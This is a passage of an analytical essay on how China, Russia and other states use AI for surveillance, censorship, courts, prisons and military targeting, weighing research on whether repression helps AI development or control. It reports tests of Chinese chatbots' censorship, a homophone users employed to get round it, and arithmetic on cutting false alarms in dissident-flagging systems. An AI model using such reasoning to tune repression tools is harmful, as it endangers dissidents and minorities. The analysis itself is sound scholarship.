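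The evidence is better on how police use the wider camera network. After the 2022 protests against covid lockdowns, officers traced participants who had covered their faces and had no contact with the police, visited them at home and warned them not to protest again. In 2025 many police bureaus announced that they had added DeepSeek's language models to their systems, often to predict risks or dispatch officers. A bureau that wants to look modern has reason to announce this even if the model has not changed its work.

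The courts provide firmer evidence. In 2019, Shanghai launched its "206 System", built by the speech-recognition company iFlyTek. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, estimates how dangerous a suspect is, and advises on arrest and suspended sentences. Two academics with inside access and data from 2018 to 2021 confirmed that it used more than 50 variables, including a suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. They also found that prosecutors told the defence only the final recommendation and did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy. Shanghai's prosecutors have since added language models that recommend sentences. A prosecutor who wants probation when the model recommends prison must explain why and complete an approval form.

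Brazilian and Malaysian courts also use AI, and some American courts have used COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that showed serious racial disparities. But defendants in China can do less about the software. OHCHR puts China's conviction rate in criminal cases at 99.9%. Ryan and colleagues concede that in such a system AI may worsen the existing threat rather than create a new type. With so few acquittals, it is also very hard to identify anyone who would have gone free without the software.

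Chinese state media counted more than 100 "smart prisons" in 2023. At Panyu Prison in Guangzhou, a facial-recognition roll call flagged prisoners who supposedly looked angry, and a psychologist intervened. Fujian's prison administration said in March 2025 that it was using DeepSeek to build profiles of inmates from their communications, family background and risk reports. One vendor advertises scores for a prisoner's "degree of viciousness". The Panyu system was installed, but the Fujian example is an official's account of a project, and the vendor's is a sales pitch. We know of consequences for prisoners only at Panyu.

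### Censorship and the people who still do it

Automation has gone further in censorship. Chinese law makes companies police their own users, and Tencent and Baidu sell smaller firms the software to do it. Ryan and colleagues find that AI now does much of the scanning, flagging and deleting of posts. They also reviewed more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that employers still want people with "political acumen" who can recognise satire, coded speech and stories that are about to become sensitive. The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840), low for white-collar work. Reviewers also report the software's mistakes so that engineers can correct them, which helps to automate the reviewers' own jobs.

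In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested one of these commercial systems, made by a leading Chinese internet company, on several real-world datasets. They found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors, and that its main strength was profiling users and sorting information on a large scale. A program that often misclassifies individual posts can still help the authorities learn who tends to write what, which may be more useful to them than deleting posts.

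Chinese chatbots also censor their answers. Ryan and colleagues asked four Chinese models, along with OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to describe images and explain their significance. Of the roughly 200 images, 160 covered 12 sensitive topics, such as the Tiananmen massacre and the Hong Kong protests of 2019, and the rest were harmless controls. They made each request in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and ran every test three times. Alibaba's Qwen showed the strongest signs of censorship, ahead of Baidu's Ernie and Zhipu's GLM. DeepSeek's model left out sensitive details, but it was small and may not have recognised the images. GPT-5 showed mild signs of moderation, and Gemini showed the fewest restrictions.

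Outright refusals were especially common when the researchers reached the Chinese models through providers based in Singapore, but some also occurred through American providers. Part of the censorship is therefore in the model itself, wherever it runs. Other researchers can repeat these tests, which makes them better evidence than a tender. However, the tests concern regime controls, which restrict free expression but don't direct police to people's homes.

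China Media Project, a research group, saw the same controls applied to breaking news in August 2025, after police in the city of Jiangyou beat people protesting over a bullying case. GLM and Moonshot's Kimi refused to answer when asked about the Jiangyou police. DeepSeek began to write about the protests, but then the whole answer disappeared. Ernie returned what looked like a prepared statement that the claim of police beatings was inaccurate because the police protect people's lives and property. The controls were patchy, though. ByteDance's Doubao described the bullying case, and users could get some information from Ernie and Kimi by writing "soy sauce", which sounds like the city's name in Chinese.

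Commercial AI models handle Uyghur and Tibetan badly because there are too few speakers to make the investment worthwhile, so the Chinese state is paying to develop models for minority languages. In 2023 the Ministry of Education set up a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing that develops models in Mongolian, Tibetan, Uyghur and Korean. One of its stated goals is a "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would track topics, analyse sentiment and give early warnings. The laboratory also aims to cover countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The platform is a research aim, and companies still advertise for censors who read Uyghur and Tibetan, which suggests that the software can't yet do the job alone.

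### A protester in the Moscow metro

A court has examined one use of facial recognition in Russia. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin travelled on the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing prison for peaceful protest. Police found pictures of the journey on Telegram, identified him and arrested him in the metro a few days later. A Russian court fined him 20,000 roubles for not giving notice of a one-man demonstration that used a "quickly assembled" object.

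In Glukhin v. Russia (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held unanimously that Russia had violated Glukhin's rights to privacy and free expression. Glukhin said officers had told him the metro's cameras recognised him. The Russian government did not expressly deny this, and the judges saw no other explanation for how the police had found him so fast. By the time of the ruling, Russia had left the European human rights system and passed a law against carrying out the court's new judgments.

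The penalty was small, and one case can't show how often Russian police do this. But the case documents every step from a peaceful act to a punishment, and independent judges have scrutinized the account, which no comparable court has done for a case from China.

### Purchases and plans since 2025

Most of the new evidence from 2026 concerns purchases. In May the Financial Times reported on more than a dozen procurement documents for upgrading China's camera network, which dates from the mid-2010s. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, the older system could find a known person but was poor at judging the intentions of anyone not already on a watch list. New cameras and software from Hikvision and Huawei raise an alert when a crowd forms, a car swerves or someone seems about to jump from a bridge. Officers can also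 search footage by typing a description, such as "a woman in a red hat".

The public security minister ordered the upgrade in 2024 after a series of violent attacks in public places, so preventing violence was at least part of the motive. The Insider's *FT*, a Russian-language account of the same investigation, puts the budgets in 12 tenders at roughly 1 to 10 million yuan per district, compared with some 300 billion yuan for the first generation of the network. The upgrade is cheap because local governments are adding functions to cameras they already own. Where they replace only the servers, the public cannot see the change.

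*How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, October 2026) describes a study by the US research group C4ADS of more than 300,000 procurement records on digital surveillance in Tibet, Xinjiang, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. A vendor may exaggerate in any one of these records, but it is hard to believe that so many agencies have been buying equipment that none of them uses. The volume of records is good evidence of a large programme, but not of what happened to any particular person.

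In reports on misuse from 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently of Chinese origin, that had asked ChatGPT for help with surveillance tools. One user wanted to debug code for a program to monitor protests on Western social media. Another wanted a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. The users wanted help with code and documents and did not ask ChatGPT to carry out the surveillance itself. The reports are useful as evidence of intentions, but OpenAI could not establish that any agency had put the tools to use. The company also chose which cases to publish, and it has cited the threat from China in its own lobbying.

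### How much of the premise is forecast

Anthropic predicts that powerful AI will free authoritarian governments from their dependence on people to carry out repression, and this prediction matters most to the argument. Repression in Xinjiang did depend on people. The platform there created more work for the authorities, who had sent 200,000 officials to visit homes and collect data and still could not properly do all the checks it required. For some families, the only protection may have been a tired official who filled in the form without asking the questions, and software that made the checks itself would remove that protection.

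Such software may be coming. Text search already saves the police from watching hours of video, but the job advertisements show that political judgement still needs a person. A law that took effect in mid-2026 forbids parents to instil ideas "not conducive to" ethnic unity, and Lopez and Ottinger (2026) argue in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that only AI could supply the labour to enforce it. They may be right about the labour, but a government's need for a tool is not evidence that the tool exists. A state can also enforce a sweeping law by punishing a few families to frighten the rest.

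The claim that authoritarian states already use AI without human-rights limits is true of China. The evidence is hard to dispute for cameras, phone data and censorship. In Xinjiang, it shows that thousands of people were detained after a computer flagged them. A court has tested at least one case from Russia. The evidence that police stations and prisons use language models still consists mostly of announcements and tenders. The same officials will very likely try to use better systems in the same way, since no domestic court or newspaper has been able to stop them. How much more those systems will let them do is less certain, and depends partly on whether the existing ones do what their sellers promise.

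## Whether unrestricted surveillance brings better AI and firmer control

The advantage premise holds that a government gains from spying on its people without limits, though it could do so and gain nothing. In civilian life, it could gain in two ways. Data and money from the police might help companies build better AI, and that AI might help the rulers stay in power. Economists have found evidence of both in China, but several political scientists doubt that AI can give rulers as much control as they hope.

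### Unrest, police contracts and software

The main evidence that repression helps a state develop AI and keep control is *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023), an economics paper on facial recognition in China. (The study of censorship software by Cao, Li and Yue has the same title.) Beraja and his colleagues propose a loop in which unrest leads the police to buy AI, the AI dampens later unrest, and the contracts lead the sellers to develop more AI.

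The researchers combined three sets of records. They measured unrest using GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world, and found 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They tracked purchases by searching almost three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, and identified 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. They measured innovation by counting the new products and major upgrades that 7,837 such companies had registered with a government ministry, and trained a program to sort this software into government, commercial and general categories.

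Prefectures, the level of government below provinces, bought more police AI in the quarter after they had more unrest. One standard deviation more unrest went with about 0.2 standard deviations more purchases (a standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average). This correlation alone doesn't establish that unrest caused the purchases, because a booming city might have both more protests and more money for software. So the economists looked for unrest that was partly due to the weather. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a prefecture has protests too, and the storm has no obvious connection to the police department's software budget. A statistical procedure picked the best predictors of unrest from 18 weather variables, combined with one another and with unrest elsewhere. The predicted unrest also raised purchases, by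 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations.

That larger figure is sensitive to how the procedure randomly splits the data. When the economists ran it with 100 random splits, the median estimate was 0.24, which still shows an effect but is closer to the simple correlation.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked. Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so a straight comparison might make it look as if AI caused unrest. The economists instead looked at weather that makes protests more likely, and found that it produced less unrest in prefectures that had already bought more police AI. One standard deviation more AI cut the effect of the weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with new cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect. Neither did AI that banks, hospitals and schools had bought, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments that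 like technology. Police departments that bought AI also hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the recruits went to desk jobs.

A reduction of a quarter is useful to a ruler but leaves most of the problem in place. The evidence for this step is also weaker than for the previous one. Although the weather is close to random, the stock of AI is not, and prefectures that bought a lot of it may have tightened control in other ways at the same time. The baseline result passes only the loosest of the usual tests of statistical significance, though it passes a stricter one when the economists control for population. They tested some rival explanations, including past unrest and the promotion prospects of local leaders, and found no support for them. They also warn against concluding that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

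The other half of the loop is the contracts' effect on the companies that won them. The economists called a contract "politically motivated" if a security agency awarded it after a quarter with above-median unrest. Within two years of its first such contract, a company had released about 10 more products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6%. About five of these were for commercial customers. The winners had not been growing unusually fast before the contracts. They were also 3.2 to 3.9 percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies that won their first contract from another branch of government in a place with similar unrest. The economists describe this as a tripling, but only about 1% of companies with politically motivated contracts exported at all.

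The number of products is a poor measure of their quality. Beraja, Kao and colleagues class most of them as "micro-inventions", and a program that recognises returning customers in a shop counts as much as a breakthrough. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from police work itself. Police contracts led to almost 10 more products than contracts from other agencies in places with similar levels of unrest. When the economists controlled for company size and contract value, the difference fell to about four and was no longer statistically significant, although it remained significant in the version that used weather to predict unrest. They consider this control too strict, since money is one of the ways a contract helps a company. That is reasonable, but a democracy can also spend money on software, so any gain that came from money does not depend on unrestricted surveillance.

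### Police data as a raw material

Data is harder for a democracy to match. In an earlier paper, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tried to isolate its effect. They start with a simple model of a company that writes software for both the police and private customers. Its commercial output is

*q* = *F*(*g*, *d*, *s*, *n*),

where *g* is the data it gets from the government, *d* is private data, *s* stands for other things that both kinds of software can share, such as tools for storing video, and *n* is the staff and equipment devoted to commercial products. The same *g* goes into the police software, because training one product on a piece of footage doesn't use the footage up. An engineer, on the other hand, can't work on two products at once. A police contract could therefore raise commercial output by supplying data or lower it by taking up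 staff.

To find out which effect was larger, the economists compared companies whose first police contracts came from prefectures with many cameras per person with those whose first contracts came from prefectures with few. Both groups gained money and official connections, but the first group presumably got more footage. Over three years, the first group released about two more commercial products than the second. The result held when the economists left out Beijing and Shanghai, and when they left out contracts from a company's home province. It also held for subsidiaries whose parent company had already won a government contract, which makes it less likely that the contract helped merely by advertising the company's quality.

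The economists could count the cameras but did not see what footage each company received. Their interpretation has some support from the founder of a leading Chinese AI company, whom they quote as saying in 2019 that the government was the largest source of data for such companies.

This research soon entered the debate about privacy law. Harvard Magazine's *Authoritarian Regimes' AI Innovation Advantage* (2022) concluded that strong data protection might amount to "inadvertent anti-industrial policies" and that the United States could fall far behind. David Yang, one of the economists, was more careful, telling the magazine that privacy rules could hurt industries that depend on data but declining to say whether the rules were justified. His study can't show how much a privacy law harms a country, because it compares companies with more and less police footage that all worked in China under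 the same national laws.

A state doesn't have to be repressive to help companies in this way. *AI-tocracy* finds that police contracts that followed unrest helped commercial software about as much as other police contracts did, or perhaps slightly more. It compares the process to the work of DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that helped to create the internet. It also cites a contract between Britain's National Health Service and Amazon for AI medical services, which required health data that isn't public. Democracies have plenty of data and large budgets. The data that rights limits keep from their companies is mostly footage of identifiable people going about their lives, and China does seem to have had an advantage there. Chinese companies held the top four places in a US government ranking of facial-recognition accuracy.

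In a working-paper version of the data study, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2021) concluded that a surveillance state's demand for AI may promote growth but can also distort innovation and draw resources away from other uses. In *AI-tocracy*, they and Kao found no sign that police contracts harmed other facial-recognition companies. But the study covered only facial recognition, so it could not show whether the boom had drawn engineers and investors away from the rest of AI.

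### From faces to frontier models

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to frontier AI. A facial-recognition company in the 2010s needed many images of the same faces from different angles, and the police had them. Developers train language models mostly on text and code, and street footage adds little to either. Chinese developers lack compute more than anything else, and the police can't supply it. Police contracts are also far too small to pay for frontier models. The recent tenders for camera upgrades were tiny compared with what a company like Zhipu has raised.

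China had some of the world's best facial recognition, yet its most advanced AI models trail the leading ones. They might be further behind without surveillance data, so the gap doesn't prove that such data is useless. But any advantage from the data has not made up for China's shortage of chips. Surveillance footage may be more useful for models that interpret video or control robots, and China could regain its advantage there.

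Repression may also make AI worse. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) weighs the benefit companies get from state surveillance data against the older argument that censorship and fear make scientists less inventive by limiting what they can read and discuss. In language software, the damage is easiest to find on political subjects. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings trained on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, with embeddings trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which the authorities regularly block. Word embeddings represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it. The two sets associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and equality.

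Outside politics, censorship seems to do little damage to Chinese models. Jennifer Pan, who studies political communication at Stanford, says in an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex that they perform very well in many domains (Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*). She once asked DeepSeek about tickets and opening times for a section of the Great Wall, and the conversation vanished when the answer mentioned Mao Zedong. Margaret Roberts, the co-author of the encyclopedia study, says in the same interview that DeepSeek would not analyse certain Chinese legal documents or got them wrong, which would be a more serious problem for a business. Neither example suggests that censorship is holding back Chinese science.

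The claim that unrestricted surveillance gives authoritarian states an advantage in AI innovation has support for one technology in one decade, but little for the models at the centre of the current race.

### What a censor's software cannot learn

The best-known objection to the idea that unrestricted surveillance brings firmer control comes from Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University (not the economist quoted above). His paper *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* describes an "authoritarian data problem". A program learns to recognise dissent from examples, but people who fear punishment stop writing down what they think, or disguise it. The more a state represses its people, the fewer useful examples it has, and the worse its software performs.

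Yang tested this on censorship. According to Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network similar to Twitter, and scored their political sensitivity with a model that a Chinese social media company uses. Yang found that AI became less accurate at censorship as existing censorship and repression increased. The loss was larger in times of crisis, when, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), people reveal their true preferences. Giving the model more posts from the censored network barely helped, but adding posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter, where they could write freely, improved its accuracy significantly.

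The last result is less reassuring than the others, because it means that open debate abroad helps to train censorship systems. *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) describes a two-way flow of data, in which free speech improves the tools of repression and censored text enters models built in democracies. The summary on Journal of Democracy's *Eddie Yang* page concludes that autocracies have the advantage in this exchange.

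Nathan Law, a Hong Kong activist and former legislator, is less worried in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship* (2026). He points out that people inside China write in puns and slang that rarely appear on Western platforms, and that in academic simulations foreign data did not make up for the bias in the domestic data. This is compatible with Yang's result if foreign posts help a good deal but don't fully make up for that bias.

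Law describes an incident from September 2025, when microphones at a military parade picked up Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin discussing organ transplants and living to 150. Mentions of "150 years old" surged on Chinese platforms before the authorities suppressed them. One WeChat user sent a colleague a joke about immortality, and the message never arrived. A program probably could not have learned beforehand that the phrase was sensitive. Presumably people had to flag it, after which the program enforced the ban even in private messages. This lack of data gave the public a little time to talk. Such a delay does the government almost no harm in a normal week, but it might matter a great deal during an uprising.

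A reader commenting on Farrell's essay questions whether the government needs good data. The reader argues that the party has ruled since 1949, and that reports from local officials and informants have been good enough to keep it in power. If that is right, a flawed program is another imperfect source of information, and would endanger the rulers only if they trusted it more than those reports. Farrell thinks this kind of error will probably last longer under authoritarian rule, because fewer people can openly point it out.

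### Too many alarms or too few

Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, make a broader argument about any system that predicts who is dangerous. Such a system gives each person a risk score, and someone has to decide how high a score counts as a threat. If the threshold is low, the police harass many innocent people and make enemies of them, but if it is high, they miss real opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the "calibration dilemma" and expect governments to swing between the two errors, tightening control until people are angry and then abruptly loosening it.

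False alarms are hard to avoid when real threats are rare. Suppose the police scan a million people, ten of whom are real threats, with a program that flags 99% of the threats and clears 99% of everyone else. It will catch about ten threats, but it will also flag about 10,000 people who are not threats. A flagged person therefore has roughly one chance in a thousand of being a threat.

In general, let *b* be the share of the population who are threats, *s* the share of threats that the program flags (its sensitivity) and *c* the share of harmless people whom it clears (its specificity). The share of flagged people who are real threats is

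*sb* / (*sb* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *b*)).

When *b* is tiny, false alarms far outnumber correct ones unless *c* is very close to 1. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here, because a program that flagged nobody would classify 99.999% of these million people correctly.

Anastasopoulos and Lian say that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. More processing power can't change the formula, but it might change *c*. If specificity rises to 99.99%, the false alarms fall from 10,000 to about 100, and roughly one flagged person in eleven is a real threat. Most secret police forces would find such a list useful. Even the list of 10,000 could be checked. At half an hour per person, this would take 5,000 hours, or a year's work for two to three officers. A second test that also cleared 99% of harmless people, and whose errors were independent of the first test's, would cut the 10,000 false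 alarms to about 100.

Whether a program can reach 99.99% accuracy depends on the task. When software matches a face to a photograph on file, there is a right answer, so engineers can measure and reduce its errors. Nobody has a comparable set of right answers for predicting who will organise a protest next year. There are few past cases to learn from, the police know only about the organisers they caught, and the next organisers will try to behave differently. Anastasopoulos and Lian make the same distinction, accepting that AI helps a government identify people it already suspects, filter predictable content and sort leads for human officers. Their argument against the prediction of dissent is strong, but it does not extend to surveillance in general.

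The dilemma also depends on false alarms harming the rulers. The mass internments in Xinjiang included people who had done nothing violent, but the anger of a minority under guard did little to threaten Beijing. A government that doesn't mind punishing the innocent can keep the threshold low. The lack of rights limits therefore lets an authoritarian state act on predictions so poor that an independent court in a democracy would reject them. This makes the state more dangerous to its own people, though not necessarily better at finding its enemies.

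Anastasopoulos and Lian's main case is China's health codes. During the pandemic, a green, yellow or red code on a person's phone could determine whether they were allowed to travel, enter a public place or even leave home. Some people whose codes turned red had to quarantine with no clear explanation and no workable appeal. In 2022, after a corruption scandal set off a run on rural banks in Henan province, local officials reportedly turned depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Demonstrations against the lockdowns spread across the country that November, and on 7 December Beijing dropped many of its restrictions.

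The case only partly supports Anastasopoulos and Lian. The officials in Henan deliberately misused a switch rather than having trouble with a threshold, and in the short run this seems to have worked. Economic strain also contributed to the December reversal, as Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge. The case does show that surveillance failed to prevent a national protest movement, which grew for months under heavy censorship, according to PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*. Yet the police then traced demonstrators who had covered their faces. The system was better at finding people after the protests than at preventing them from protesting, as the difference between prediction and identification would suggest.

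Surveillance failed in Iran for a different reason. After the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed AI cameras to detect women who broke the law requiring them to cover their hair, but many women kept breaking it. Uncovered hair is easy to see, and so many women were defying the law that the cameras probably produced too many correct alarms for anyone to act on. Rare events can't explain this failure, though Anastasopoulos and Lian count the cameras as another example of the limits of AI. Cameras can identify lawbreakers, but the state still needs people to punish them, and the threat of punishment stops being credible when enough people break a law together. In January 2026 millions protested in all 31 provinces, and the government survived by shooting at them. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

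Fear of surveillance can make up for its inaccuracy, at least for a time. Anastasopoulos and Lian use the example of the panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's prison design, in which inmates behave because a guard might be watching. They grant that people who believe in an all-seeing AI will censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor. But they call this a bluff and expect it to fail once people see a mask defeat a camera or an official abuse a health code.

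Learning that a surveillance system makes mistakes can frighten people, if a mistake can send them to a camp. The greater danger for the ruler is that people have less reason to be loyal if the police arrest the loyal about as often as the disloyal. Fear works as an incentive only when obedience offers some protection. A ruler would therefore want a system that is right fairly often and that people believe is right almost always, which is a much lower standard than perfect prediction.

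### Language models that read everything

Most of the evidence so far concerns software that matches faces or scores posts, but a language model can read someone's messages, travel records and police file together and explain in writing why the person looks suspicious. This ability might weaken the calibration dilemma in several ways.

Language models should reduce the data problem. Developers train them on text from around the world, much of it uncensored, so a censor who uses one starts with the kind of outside data that helped a lot in Eddie Yang's experiment. An official can also describe a newly forbidden subject in a sentence instead of collecting thousands of examples. Yang argues in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI* that changes to algorithms, computing power or the amount of data are not enough to solve the problem. That seems too strong for coded language, since a better model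 will recognize more puns. But he is right about self-censorship, because it leaves no text for a model to analyze.

Checking alarms could also take much less human work. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that if people have to verify each alarm, the system loses the speed and scale that made it attractive. But a language model could go through 10,000 files overnight. How much this helps depends on whether the model makes different mistakes from the program that raised the alarms. If both learned from the same police records, they will tend to flag the same innocent people, and the model will catch few of the program's mistakes.

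Accounts differ on how far governments have removed people from surveillance and censorship. *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (Barez, Friend and colleagues, 2025) describes today's surveillance systems as having "no human in the loop". Law writes that in Chinese censorship, software does the first scan and people make the final decision, especially in ambiguous cases. He also cites a study by the research group InterSecLab, which used leaked documents and found that analysts review the alerts from surveillance systems that China exports, adjust the systems' sensitivity and decide what to do next. Law's evidence is more specific, and it fits the job advertisements for human censors.

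If machines were replacing people on a large scale, China's spending on "stability maintenance" should eventually fall. Taiwan's Institute for National Defence and Security Research estimated this spending at 1,332 billion yuan in 2019, more than China's official military budget of 1,190 billion. The drop in police hiring that Beraja, Kao and colleagues found suggests this may be happening, but Law says it remains unclear whether AI has reduced the total cost much.

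Language models might help a ruler most by bypassing local officials. Anastasopoulos and Lian point out that officials hide unrest when their superiors want stability and exaggerate threats when their superiors want vigilance, so the software learns from false reports. Roberts notes in the interview with Truex that a government with automated surveillance would depend less on people whose interests differ from its own. County officials have a harder time distorting the output of a model that processes citizens' own messages than of one that processes the county's reports. But those messages would contain only what citizens are willing to write, and citizens will adapt. Pan adds that language models also produce huge amounts of new text for censors to sort, and she doesn't know whether the work will become cheaper on balance.

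So language models probably weaken the dilemma without removing it. They can reduce the work of reading and checking, and perhaps the rate of false alarms, but dissidents will still be rare and frightened people will still keep quiet. Any estimate of the improvement is a forecast, because the experiments on older software don't show how large it will be.

Roberts describes another source of control, the answers people get from chatbots. People who used to get information from many websites increasingly ask a chatbot, and a small number of companies run the best ones. China can block ChatGPT, and then most people will use DeepSeek or another domestic model that has to follow the censorship rules. A government that controls those answers doesn't need to predict what any particular citizen will do, so the difficulty of predicting rare events doesn't limit this kind of control.

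## Military AI and the value of fewer restraints

The military form of the advantage premise is that an army whose machines can select and attack targets without human approval will act faster than one whose machines have to wait, and will therefore win. Authoritarian states should be quicker to build such an army, because no court, parliament or newspaper can hold them to account when a machine kills the wrong people. On this reasoning, a democracy that insists on human approval chooses a policy that will make it lose.

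No treaty deals specifically with lethal autonomous weapons, which campaigners call killer robots. The rights limits on them come from the general laws of war, which require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions before attacking. Much of the military AI in use today instead helps officers make decisions by sorting through data and recommending a target or a plan.

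### What an army gains without human approval

The simplest gain from removing human approval is time. A person needs seconds or minutes to study an image and approve an attack, and a missile approaching a ship may arrive sooner. For this reason, navies have for decades had guns that fire at incoming missiles automatically. Officers think of combat as a loop in which each side observes, works out what is happening, decides and acts. The side that finishes first leaves the other reacting to a situation that has already changed. But the value of a few seconds depends on the target, and waiting for approval makes almost no difference when the target is a radar station that hasn't moved in a month.

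Autonomy also helps against jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone steers by video and loses control when a jammer cuts the radio link, often just before the drone reaches its target. Software that follows the target on its own for the last stretch solves this problem. Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS estimated in 2025 that such software had raised the share of drones that hit their targets in Ukraine from 10–20% to 70–80%. At those rates, an army would need one or two drones per hit instead of five to ten.

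That is a large gain, but a pilot normally chooses the target before the software takes over, so the gain doesn't come from removing human approval. Russia and Ukraine have also overcome jamming with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, a method that requires no AI.

The case for removing people is stronger when an army uses many weapons at once. A pilot can fly only one drone at a time, so an army that wants to send hundreds together needs either hundreds of pilots or drones that coordinate themselves. The Chinese military has asked suppliers for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Nobody can watch 80 video feeds and approve each shot. A commander could still approve an area, a type of target and a time limit in advance, which would keep some human control, though less than approving each shot.

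### Errors that hurt the attacker

Software that recognises a tank in a photograph may not be able to interpret what is happening around the tank. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that the risk of misidentifying a target was "incredibly high", according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*.

The military advantage of letting AI fire without human approval depends on how many civilians are nearby. Suppose a program correctly labels 95% of military vehicles and wrongly labels 5% of civilian vehicles as military. In a town with 20 military vehicles and 980 civilian ones, it would target 19 military vehicles and 49 civilian ones. An army that let it fire without human approval would use most of its ammunition on civilian vehicles. On a front line with 900 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, the same program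 would target 855 military vehicles and only 5 civilian ones. Requiring human approval therefore sacrifices less military value in places with many civilians, where it also protects more people.

Even on a front line with no civilians, a targeting program has to distinguish the enemy's vehicles from its own side's. This is difficult in Ukraine, where both armies use tanks of the same Soviet designs. An army with no concern for civilians still needs the program to identify vehicles correctly, so that it doesn't destroy its own tanks.

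In a crisis, speed can also start a war that neither government wants. A machine that mistakes a patrol for an attack may open fire before anyone in either capital knows, and the other side's machines may fire back. Commanders can't plan around a weapon if they don't know what it will do, too. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reported that the ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with a bullet, whose path is predictable.

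These objections are practical rather than moral, so an authoritarian general has the same reasons as a democratic one to worry about friendly fire, accidental war and weapons that don't work as intended.

### What the Chinese army is buying

Chinese strategists divide the modernisation of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) into three overlapping stages: "mechanization", which brings in advanced machinery; "informatization", which adds networks and data; and "intelligentization", which uses AI to decide faster and strike more precisely. One Chinese general called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors, according to *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024). The PLA has not published official guidance on how it would fight an intelligentized war, and it keeps its definitions deliberately vague.

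In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 public requests from the PLA to suppliers in 2023 and 2024. They work at CSET, the Georgetown research centre that promoted the race argument under Biden. The PLA wanted software to find American ships and submarines, combine data from many sensors, recommend targets, predict political events abroad and produce deepfakes. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting.

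Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the requests led to working systems or any competitive advantage. They left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles to later research, so their findings are mainly about software that informs people's decisions.

Interest in DeepSeek's models grew quickly in 2025. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of procurement documents in six months that explicitly called for tools based on them. Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to The Jerusalem Post. The state-owned arms maker Norinco has also shown the P60, a military vehicle that runs on DeepSeek. But how widely China has deployed such systems is a state secret, according to the Taipei Times (2025).

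Anthropic writes of DeepSeek models "deployed to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles". McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites PLA requests for DeepSeek-based systems to command groups of such vehicles, but these requests don't show that a swarm is in service. Anthropic also forecasts that a new capability could reach the field within weeks, whereas the PLA's own documents usually allow months for a prototype.

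### Why the PLA might hesitate

Chinese defence experts are less confident about AI than their government's slogans suggest. Bresnick read 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles. The experts worried that AI can't explain its recommendations, can't reliably tell fighters from civilians, and might attack friendly forces or escalate a conflict. Most thought the United States was ahead. Researchers at Tsinghua University said Chinese military AI was "still in its infancy", which Bresnick considers an exaggeration.

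A lack of data is a particular weakness of China's military AI. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, so it has little combat data for training weapons. Its exercises are smaller and less intense than real battles, and experts from a naval academy complained that the armed forces still keep some records on paper. The police data that helped Chinese facial-recognition companies is of little use for this purpose, because street footage does not show what sensors would detect in a naval battle off Taiwan.

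These articles predate the current language models, and some of the experts who wrote them had no access to secret programmes. On the other hand, criticising the PLA can damage a Chinese expert's career, so the doubts they published are probably sincere. They still favoured developing the weapons, so their doubts reflected concerns about readiness rather than any objection in principle.

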